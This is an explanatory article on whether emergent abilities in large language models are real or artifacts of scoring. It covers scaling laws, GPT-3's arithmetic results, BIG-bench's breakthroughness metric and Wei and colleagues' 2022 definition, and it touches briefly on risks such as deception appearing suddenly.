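# The Debate over Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models

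## What it means to say that an ability emerged

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger models have, and that no one would have predicted from the small models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps in performance come from the way researchers score the answers. The dispute is still open enough that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both the definition and the objection.

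### Training and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are units of text such as words, parts of words or digits. Given the start of a sentence, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually comes next in the training text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this over billions of tokens of text that nobody has labeled by type, such as arithmetic or recipes.

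Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at six operations per parameter per token: about two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI built and described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. People use "scale" loosely to mean parameters, compute or data.

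Cross-entropy loss measures how good the predictions are. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. If a model gave the next three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average would be 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Kaplan's models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8.

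Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss on text kept out of training falls with scale in a very regular way. For a model of N parameters with enough data, their fitted formula is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

This is a scaling law. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by the same factor, about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 2.83 at 100 million parameters and 2.38 at a billion. Similar laws hold for data and compute. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude and saw only small departures from it. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory in 2020 of why loss follows such a law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear.

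So a developer can predict a large model's loss fairly well before paying for the model, but can't tell from the formula whether it will be able to add. Loss is an average over every kind of token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular task. Suppose one token in a million completes a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 0.01 to 0.99. The larger model is nearly perfect at sums where the smaller one was hopeless, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000046, which is too small to notice on a graph.

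Kaplan and colleagues warn that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability." They compare loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies lie behind it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarizes a later hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues, that models learn many separate skills abruptly and the loss curve looks smooth because it adds up many small steps. This would reconcile smooth loss with sudden gains in ability, but smooth loss alone is not evidence for it, because gradually improving skills would also add up to a smooth curve.

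### Tests and scoring rules

Researchers test a model's abilities by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of 204 tasks published in 2022, supplied many of the examples in the debate. Another benchmark, MMLU, combines tests in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics.

A model trained only to continue text might follow a question with another question instead of an answer. To avoid this, researchers use few-shot prompting. They put a few solved examples in the prompt before the new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. GPT-3's prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples.

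A change of prompt can raise a large model's score and lower a small one's. In LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues ran, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right without examples. When the researchers recast the task as filling in a blank and supplied examples, it got 86%, while the score of the smallest model in the series fell by almost 20 points. A graph of score against size would therefore look steeper with the second prompt than with the first, even though the models are the same.

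One way to score the answers is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer is 1,462, a reply of 1,463 scores 0, the same as a reply of 7. For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually compute how probable the model considers each option as a continuation of the prompt, rather than having it write an answer. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option is the most probable and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31 gets 0, but it would get 1 if those two numbers were swapped.

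Partial-credit metrics respond to smaller changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares ordinary accuracy with one such metric, the Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, while a model that gives 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of the others scores 0.48.

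Every score also needs to be compared with the chance baseline, which is the score expected from blind guessing. The baseline is 25% on four-option questions, 50% on true-or-false questions, and close to zero under exact match when the model has to produce a number or a phrase. On a hundred four-option questions, a guesser will often get anywhere from 21 to 29 right by luck, so a score of 28 is weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

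### A curve with a jump

A scaling curve plots performance on a task against scale. Each point is a separate model rather than a stage in one model's training. In the cases that started the debate, the smaller models perform at about chance, and the next one or two models perform well above it. On MMLU, for instance, Wei and colleagues report that models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better on average than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better.

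The horizontal axis on these graphs is almost always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. Researchers use this scale because the models may range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ operations, a factor of a million, and an ordinary axis would crowd all but the largest against the left edge. But a logarithmic axis can make a steady increase look sudden. If a score rises in proportion to compute, from 1% at 10²² operations to 10% at 10²³ and 100% at 10²⁴, it forms a straight line on an ordinary axis but a curve that stays low and then rises steeply on a logarithmic one. A bend in the curve is therefore weak evidence that anything changed suddenly. The axis can't be the whole explanation for the reported jumps, though, because loss changes smoothly when plotted on the same kind of axis.

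The gaps between model sizes matter too. GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained. Among the first seven, each model has between 1.7 and 2.8 times as many parameters as the one before, but the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion, is a factor of 13. If a score is low at 13 billion and high at 175 billion, it may have jumped at some point in between or climbed steadily, and we can't tell which because the series has no model between those sizes.

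Jumps in ability have always been the exception. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement with model size on most of the tasks they tried, and the debate is about the tasks where performance jumped.

### "More Is Different"

The word "emergence" came to this field from the natural sciences, largely through the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large collections of particles have properties that can't be predicted by simply extrapolating from a few particles, and that understanding those properties is research as fundamental as any other. His best example is superconductivity, in which a metal loses its electrical resistance at low temperature. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all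 the laws they needed. The essay ends with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Wei and colleagues trace to this essay their general definition of emergence, in which quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behavior.

Language model researchers borrow Anderson's idea loosely. He was writing about how the sciences relate to one another, which is a much larger subject than a benchmark score rising above chance. Scientists who study emergence also don't agree that it has to be abrupt. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that it requires a new and simpler description of the system, but not a discontinuity. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty and treats discontinuity and unpredictability as separate characteristics that may or may not accompany it.

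### Sudden, unpredicted, untrained

People who say that an ability emerged can mean that it appeared suddenly, that nobody could have predicted it, or that nobody trained the model to have it. These are different claims, but people often make them together and regularly treat evidence for one as if it supported the others.

Whether an ability appeared suddenly depends on the shape of the curve that plots performance against model size. To establish suddenness, a researcher needs models of closely spaced sizes, enough test questions to distinguish a small gain from luck, and some check on whether the scoring rule gave no credit for partial progress.

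Whether an ability was predictable depends on what people could have known beforehand, and the shape of the curve doesn't settle that. Water freezes suddenly, but at a known temperature, while a gradual improvement can surprise people who never tested the smaller models. The best evidence that an ability was predictable is a forecast written down before the larger model was trained. Showing afterwards that a curve would have fitted is much weaker evidence, and people's surprise doesn't show that a forecast was impossible.

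Whether the model was trained for the ability is the least clear of the three. In one sense, developers train a base model only to predict tokens. Wei and colleagues rely on this sense when they call few-shot tasks unpredictable partly because pre-training does not explicitly include them. Krakauer and colleagues cite other studies that call abilities such as legal reasoning and analogy emergent simply because the model had no explicit training for them. But text from the web contains many worked sums, translations and exam questions, and a model that has learned to predict those has had a kind of practice at the tasks.

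A claim that a model was never trained on something has to be checked against its training data. OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to keep only English, but the model could still translate a little between English and French. Brown and colleagues report that a small amount of French, about 10 megabytes, had passed through the filter. They had a related problem with GPT-3 itself. They tried to remove benchmark questions from its training data, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much.

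The debate matters beyond its technical details because the abilities at stake include dangerous ones, not just unscrambling words and answering quiz questions. Wei and colleagues included a section on emergent risks, which lists deception and the production of harmful content as behaviors that might appear only in future models. Ganguli and colleagues argued in the same year, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow. If an ability such as breaking into computer systems can go from absent to strong between one model and the next without warning, a developer who finds no sign of it in the smaller model has learned very little about the larger one. If the ability grows gradually and someone measures it in a way that detects the early progress, the developer has time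 to prepare.

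## Three-digit addition and the first reports of sudden jumps

The debate goes back to arithmetic tests that OpenAI gave its models in 2020. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 could calculate without training aimed at arithmetic, so they wrote ten tests of 2,000 random problems each and ran all eight models in the series on them. Each prompt contained 50 solved problems followed by a new one, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. For three-digit addition, they drew both numbers at random from 0 to 999, so about a fifth of the problems included at least one number with fewer than three digits.

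| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Subtraction followed the same pattern. GPT-3 got 98.9% of the two-digit problems and 94.2% of the three-digit ones right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got about half of the two-digit problems and fewer than a tenth of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 still got most additions with longer numbers wrong, answering about a quarter of the four-digit problems and 9% of the five-digit ones correctly.

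Brown and colleagues called this a "significant jump" between the two largest models and credited GPT-3 with "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic." When describing the tests, they didn't say that the jump was unpredictable or that anything inside the model had changed abruptly.

GPT-3's developers were more concerned that it might have memorized the answers. They searched its training data for the three-digit test problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also looked like failed calculations, since it often failed to carry a 1. This is good evidence that it hadn't memorized these problems. But the search didn't measure how many worked sums with other numbers were in the training text, and a model could learn to carry from those.

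The score for three-digit addition rose 72 points between the two largest models, which are nearly four doublings apart in size. That averages about 19 points per doubling, compared with 7.5 points for the doubling before. The rise is steep, but two-digit scores rose earlier. Anyone who saw the 13-billion-parameter model get half of the two-digit sums right could reasonably have expected a larger model to improve on three digits, though this is easy to see in hindsight.

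The size of the jump also depends on the prompt. On two-digit addition, the gap between the two largest models is 45 points with 50 solved examples, 27 points with one example and 62 points with none. The 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example (73%) than with 50. GPT-3 depended less on examples than the smaller model did. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists its score on three-digit addition without examples as 34.2%, about four times the 13-billion-parameter model's score with 50.

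Exact-match scoring and the missing model sizes can't fully explain the jump in addition. Something about addition itself must also have contributed, because another test in the same paper had the same scoring and the same missing sizes, yet its scores rose without a jump. In that test, Brown and colleagues gave the models words whose letters had been shifted round in a cycle, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", and asked for the original. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 4.6%, 9.3%, 10.7%, 14.5%, 16.7%, 21.9%, 27.7% and 37.9%.

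There is also no fixed size at which language models learn to add. Three of the newer models in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), with between 7 and 9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only half of OpenAI's two-digit problems right, though the two sets of problems may have differed somewhat.

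### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

Two years after GPT-3, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used these sums in an argument about policy. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, they argued that developers can predict a large model's overall loss before they train it, but not which specific skills it will have. The team worked at the AI company Anthropic, and several members, including Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, had also worked on GPT-3.

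Ganguli and colleagues compared performance on a single task to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than the average for a season. The comparison explains how one task can depart from a smooth average, but not why performance should stay flat for a long stretch and then leap. They said it was unclear when or why this happens.

Three-digit addition was the first of their three examples. The second was the performance of DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU's exam questions. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The largest model is more than 40 times the size of those small ones, so the comparison can't show how quickly the score rose in between.

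The third example was a series of Google models that write short computer programs. Between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, the share of generated programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude in model size. This is better evidence of a sharp change, because the larger model has only about twice as many parameters as the smaller one. But the change is also the smallest of the three, and most of the larger model's programs still failed.

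All three curves come from results already published in other papers. Their shape is evidence about whether the skills appeared suddenly. It is also the only support the examples offer for the claim that nobody could have predicted the skills, since they include no failed forecast.

Ganguli and colleagues drew their policy lesson from the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable skills. Scaling laws encourage companies to build bigger models by making the investment safer, since a company can work out what a given improvement in loss will cost. But the company can't use the same laws to predict what the model will be able to do once people use it, or whether it will have a harmful skill that smaller models lacked. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged the gap between this worry and their evidence, describing the skills in their three examples as "relatively anodyne."

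They also pointed to a kind of surprise unrelated to model size. A language model accepts any text as input, so its developers may not know about a skill until someone tries it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had given GPT-3 further training for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to talk about anything. Nobody would have predicted this from a scaling curve, because the model already had the skill and nobody had tested for it.

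### "Emergence" and "phase transitions"

Ganguli and colleagues called the jumps "abrupt specific capability scaling", but the term that caught on was "emergence". The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) had used it a month earlier, in a January 2022 blog post titled *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which argued that Anderson's "More Is Different" applies to AI. Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, even a gradual one, and reserved "phase transition" for the sharp cases. The post was part of *More Is Different for AI*, a series about the risks of future systems. Later that year, Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from the post.

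A week after the first post, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt described emergent behavior as new capabilities that nobody explicitly designed or intended and that arise simply from scaling. This differs from a qualitative change, which a developer might produce intentionally, so the two posts already made much of the later confusion over the word possible.

Steinhardt's examples were broader than benchmark scores. They were changes in what researchers could do, and they took years. The price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, which made it practical to learn translation from millions of sentences. Deep neural networks rose once researchers had enough computing power to train them.

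The other two examples are closer to the later debate. GPT-3's developers tested translation with a few examples in the prompt and scored it with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The score rose from 5 to 25 as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. BLEU gives some credit to a partly correct translation, so this jump is harder to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring. The last example was "grokking", which Power and colleagues reported in 2021 after training small networks on artificial logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 training steps, the networks correctly answered every problem they had trained on and almost no new ones. At around 100,000 steps their accuracy on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. The size of the network stayed the same throughout, so grokking shows that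 a network can improve abruptly with longer training but is not evidence about larger models.

Steinhardt dated these four cases to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded from them that breaks in trend were becoming more common and that people who forecast AI by extending trends should expect more of them. Four hand-picked cases, two of them from the previous two years, are weak evidence of a trend. In a footnote, Steinhardt acknowledged probable selection bias and offered to bet on more phase transitions.

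### BIG-bench and its breakthroughs

BIG-bench made the search for jumps a large collective project. Researchers at Google asked others in the field for difficult and varied tasks. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was a contributor, counts 450 authors from 132 institutions. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters and had human raters do the tasks for comparison. Larger models generally did better, but even the largest did poorly compared with people.

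To find the tasks with jumps, Srivastava and colleagues, who wrote up the project in 2022, gave each task a score they called breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out the formula along with its companion, linearity. Line up the models from smallest to largest and call the change in performance from each model to the next a step. Then

breakthroughness = (best result − worst result) ÷ root median square of the steps

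linearity = (best result − worst result) ÷ root mean square of the steps

Both scores are negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best one. They differ only in that breakthroughness uses the median and linearity uses the mean. One very large step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a curve with a single jump gets a high breakthroughness and a low linearity. If performance climbs in equal steps, the two scores are the same, and for eight models, which have seven steps between them, both would be 7.

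The formula clearly separates GPT-3's curves on three-digit addition and the shifted letters. On addition, the total rise is 80.25 points and the median step is 0.25, so breakthroughness is 321, while linearity is 2.9. On the shifted letters, breakthroughness is 7.2 and linearity is 6.1, both close to the 7 that a steady climb would give.

But a high breakthroughness doesn't require a sudden rise. Suppose OpenAI had trained two more models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and they got 30% and 55% of the three-digit sums right. The rise would then take three roughly equal steps, and few people would call it a jump. Breakthroughness would still be 268, because more than half of the steps would still be tiny. The formula detects a long flat stretch with a rise at the end. It uses model sizes only to put the results in order, so the gaps between sizes don't affect it.

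About 5% of the 204 tasks, or around ten, showed breakthroughs, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023). These included reading the International Phonetic Alphabet, unscrambling words and spotting offensive content in a mixture of Hindi and English. On other tasks performance improved smoothly, and on some it didn't improve at all. The 5% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all abilities that appear suddenly, because the organizers were especially interested in tasks that showed breakthroughs and the contributors chose what to submit.

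Arithmetic was again among the breakthroughs. On BIG-bench's arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* later described this as the flip of a switch, after which GPT-3 could suddenly add. In OpenAI's original test, though, the 13-billion-parameter model did better than chance but still got more than nine in ten three-digit sums wrong.

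### Smooth progress under the jumps

The BIG-bench team found that as models grew, performance tended to improve gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge or memory, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or "brittle" metrics, which give no credit for a near miss. The team also found that the log-probability of the correct answer (the negative of the cross-entropy loss) was already improving among small models whose accuracy had not changed. Wei and colleagues repeated the analysis on six of the tasks and got the same result. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues made this kind of result central to their objection when they reanalyzed GPT-3's arithmetic and the BIG-bench tasks.

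An even earlier version appears in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), in which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues prompted models of the GPT-3 family with "What is 6 times 4?" and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The smallest models favored small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to favor multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly across the full range of model sizes.

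Henighan and colleagues ran a similar test with the first and second presidents of the United States. Middle-sized models put most of their probability on George Washington for both. A grader would mark the second answer wrong and see no progress, although the models had at least learned to answer with a president. From only these two examples, Henighan and colleagues described both sides of the later dispute, reporting smooth improvement in the loss and qualitative "phases of learning" in the same paragraph.

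Smooth improvement in log-probability is weaker evidence against a jump than it looks, because a model can raise the probability of the right answer without getting better at choosing it. For example, a model that learns only that the answer to a sum is usually a three-digit number might give each of the 900 three-digit numbers a probability of 1 in 900. The loss falls considerably because the right answer is far more probable than before, but the 899 wrong three-digit answers are now just as probable as the right one.

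*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) therefore compared right and wrong options directly, on six BIG-bench tasks where accuracy jumps suddenly. It used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and equals e raised to the power of the loss. For models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, the perplexity gap between right and wrong options began to widen at about the point where accuracy began to rise sharply, once the model's perplexity on general text fell below 8. So on those tasks, something relevant to choosing the answer did change at the jump, even if the right answer had been getting more probable for some time.

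The format of the question also mattered. One BIG-bench task gave the model a row of emojis and asked which film they described. One of the simplest models gave a repetitive answer about a man who was a man, one of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. When the researchers offered a choice of titles instead, Quanta Magazine reports, accuracy rose more gradually with size. The choices probably made the question easier, since a model that connects a fish with the sea can pick *Finding Nemo* from a list long before it can produce the title by itself. Partial credit can't explain the change, because a multiple-choice answer is still either right or wrong. The task nevertheless appears in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list Jason Wei later compiled.

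## The 2022 paper that named emergent abilities

In June 2022, Jason Wei of Google and 15 co-authors from Google, DeepMind, Stanford University and the University of North Carolina posted a paper that collected the scattered jumps and named them emergent abilities. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that August. Wei and colleagues trained no new models. They took scaling curves that other researchers had published since GPT-3 and picked out the ones with jumps. Their evidence is therefore limited to the model sizes those researchers chose, and any weakness in how those researchers scored the answers also affects it.

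Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger models have, and that extrapolating a scaling law from the small models would not have directly predicted. They join the two parts with "thus", as if the second followed from the first. It does, almost trivially, if the prediction comes from extending the curve of task scores, because when every small model scores at chance, the extended curve gives chance for the large model too. But someone might still predict the jump from a different measurement, such as the loss on the task. Wei and colleagues also call the change a phase transition that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems, but a flat curve of scores can't establish this broader claim.

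In practice, the paper uses two criteria. A few-shot task is emergent if models score no better than chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. A technique, such as a prompting method, is emergent if it helps large models but has no effect on small ones or makes them worse. Neither criterion sets a numerical threshold, so someone has to judge each curve by eye. Both are narrower than Steinhardt's use of the word, which included gradual changes. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe the 2022 definition as the one academic researchers use most.

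### Where the jumps appeared

The few-shot examples come from five families of models. Besides GPT-3, LaMDA and Gopher, these are DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about as much training compute, and Google's PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters. The examples of techniques include a few other models, such as FLAN, a version of LaMDA with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. This is a selection from the table in which Wei and colleagues list the scale at which each ability appeared:

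| Ability or technique | First model to show it | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written intermediate steps | LaMDA, 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| BIG-bench "modified arithmetic" | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on math word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
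| Instruction tuning | FLAN, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Relating words such as compass directions to a grid drawn in text | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest compute figure is about 28,000 times the smallest, so there is no general size at which models start to gain abilities. Wei and colleagues also said that the scale at which a single ability appears is not fixed. On BIG-bench's modified arithmetic task, which includes three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score jumped at 13 billion parameters. The LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters used the same amount of compute, 2.3 × 10²² operations, but scored close to zero, and LaMDA's score did not jump until 68 billion parameters.

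The paper's best illustration is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3 might have failed because it was designed to process text in only one direction, and they proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both. PaLM, which also processes text in one direction, later performed at chance with 62 billion parameters but above chance with 540 billion.

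This is the closest thing in the paper to a failed forecast. Experts saw that performance wasn't improving with scale and proposed a change of design, which turned out to be unnecessary. But they had only offered a possible explanation and hadn't predicted that a larger model would fail. The PaLM family also has just three sizes, and the largest has nearly nine times as many parameters as the next, so nobody can tell from these results whether the ability arrived suddenly.

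Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known of the techniques. The solved examples in the prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer, and the model then writes out its steps before answering. With LaMDA, this beat ordinary prompting on math word problems only at around 10²³ training operations. Instruction tuning also helped only at around 10²³ operations, and it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at following new instructions. Shortly afterwards, however, Sanh and colleagues got similar behavior from a smaller model, with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture.

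PaLM's middle model, with 62 billion parameters, is harder to fit into the definition, under which larger models have an emergent ability that smaller ones lack. It did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks that both GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had failed, including the one about guessing films from emojis, even though it had fewer parameters than either. It also used less compute, 2.9 × 10²³ operations compared with 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 5.5 × 10²³ for LaMDA.

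Wei and colleagues concluded that scale isn't the only factor and that better data, architecture or training could bring an ability to smaller models. That seems right, but it means the definition works only within a single family of similarly trained models. A finding that an ability appears at 100 billion parameters describes the models people had built by 2022 and is little evidence of what any model of that size must be able to do.

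### Scoring rules as a partial explanation

Wei and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism that came in 2023. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence." A model that gets steadily better at each digit of a sum will score near zero until it can get all the digits right.

Wei and colleagues looked for progress that the scores might have hidden. They repeated the BIG-bench team's comparison of scores with cross-entropy loss, using six tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss had been falling while the scores were still flat. They called the tasks emergent anyway, because the falling loss didn't explain why the scores jumped or make it easy to predict when they would.

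The details of these plots are more favorable to them than the headline result. In three of the tasks, the model writes an answer, and the loss curve bends at the same point where the score starts to rise sharply. In the other three, the model chooses from a list of options. At first, as models grew, the loss fell on both the right and wrong options, so the models weren't getting better at choosing between them. The two losses diverged at about the scale where accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found much the same with different models.

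Wei et al. also tried BIG-bench's partial-credit metrics, which score an answer by its resemblance to the correct one and include BLEU, a translation metric. On three tasks with written answers, the jump appeared under every metric BIG-bench supplied. They left out two other tasks, unscrambling words and following instructions to repeat text, because they thought only exact match made sense for them. The results are evidence against the idea that the jumps come from the scoring method, but they cover only three tasks, and a metric designed to compare sentences may not measure progress in something like arithmetic very well.

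"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" argues that scoring methods can't fully explain the jumps in performance, mainly because jumps also occur on classification tasks. In these tasks the model picks one option, so there is no long answer in which small errors can add up. Five of the eight curves in the paper's main figure are for classification tasks: detecting figures of speech, TruthfulQA, the text grid, MMLU and Word in Context.

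The argument counts against one version of the scoring explanation but not another. Multiple-choice accuracy still marks each question simply right or wrong, so steady progress could still look like a jump if, on many questions, the correct option gains probability but stays just behind a wrong one before overtaking it.

The five curves are also weak evidence of suddenness. Four of them depend on the widest gaps between model sizes: a factor of 13 in parameters for GPT-3, 39 for Gopher, 10 for Chinchilla and almost 9 for PaLM. The fifth, figures of speech, includes LaMDA, which has 13 closely spaced sizes, but *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* excluded that task because the test set was too small and the results varied too much. The 2022 paper's appendix has a better example, a BIG-bench task about judging whether statements about sports are plausible.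 LaMDA's ability on that task appeared between 69 and 137 billion parameters, which is only one doubling.

Wei and colleagues offered intuitions about what might cause a real jump but did not test them. A problem that requires a certain number of sequential steps might need a network with at least about that many layers, and a test of facts might need a model with enough parameters to store them. They admitted that there were "few compelling explanations".

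### How the list reached 137

The figure of 137 comes from a list on Wei's own website. Berti and colleagues refer readers to the paper's appendix for it, but that appendix sorts only the BIG-bench tasks. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* adds together four groups:

- 67 BIG-bench tasks
- 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU
- 7 tasks from individual papers
- 12 prompting strategies

The count of 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks is surprising because the project itself had reported breakthroughs on about 5% of its 204 tasks, or around ten. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and counted a task as emergent only if both confidently agreed that it was. They acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgment and published every label so that others could check. By their labels, performance improves smoothly on 58 tasks and jumps on 67, no model beats chance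 on 45, and the other 40 fit none of these groups. Jumps were therefore more common on BIG-bench than smooth improvement by this count.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of models. Of the 67 tasks, 42 count as emergent only because of PaLM. Without PaLM, 25 remain, about 12% of the total. That is still more than twice the 5% that BIG-bench reported, so the criterion for emergence must matter too.

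BIG-bench's breakthroughness formula divides the total rise by the typical step between one model and the next, so noise lowers the score. Suppose eight models take a test with four options per question and score 25%, 28%, 24%, 27%, 25%, 28%, 24% and 45%. Only the eighth is doing better than guessing, so someone sorting by eye would call the task emergent. The total rise is 21 points and the typical step is 3, so the breakthroughness is 7, the same as for eight models that improved in equal steps. Exact-match tasks don't have this problem, because models that fail them consistently score close to zero and the typical step is tiny. The formula therefore misses many multiple-choice jumps that a person would spot. A person may also spot jumps that are only luck, though. One task on the list, about logical arguments, has just 32 questions, so each answer changes the score by about 3 percentage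 points.

The two methods also classify some individual tasks differently. Berti and colleagues list a task about the periodic table among the BIG-bench tasks that score high on breakthroughness, while Wei and colleagues put it among the smooth ones. Even Google researchers sorted the same tasks differently within a few months. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), which has Tay and Wei among its authors, assembled an "emergent suite" of 21 BIG-bench tasks. Most of the suite was meant to be tasks on which PaLM's performance stayed flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose sharply at 540 billion, along with some that were very hard even for the largest PaLM. The suite includes StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, which Wei and colleagues had listed under GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, and a navigation task they had filed under "no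 model better than random".

The sorting also showed no clear pattern in which kinds of task tend to jump, even when Wei and colleagues compared the keywords attached to each task. Arithmetic, the original example, had relatively few jumps. The BIG-bench tasks with "arithmetic" in their names fell into different groups. Simple arithmetic improved smoothly, modified arithmetic jumped, and multistep arithmetic stayed flat. The task called just "arithmetic" had jumped at a billion parameters and went into the leftover group.

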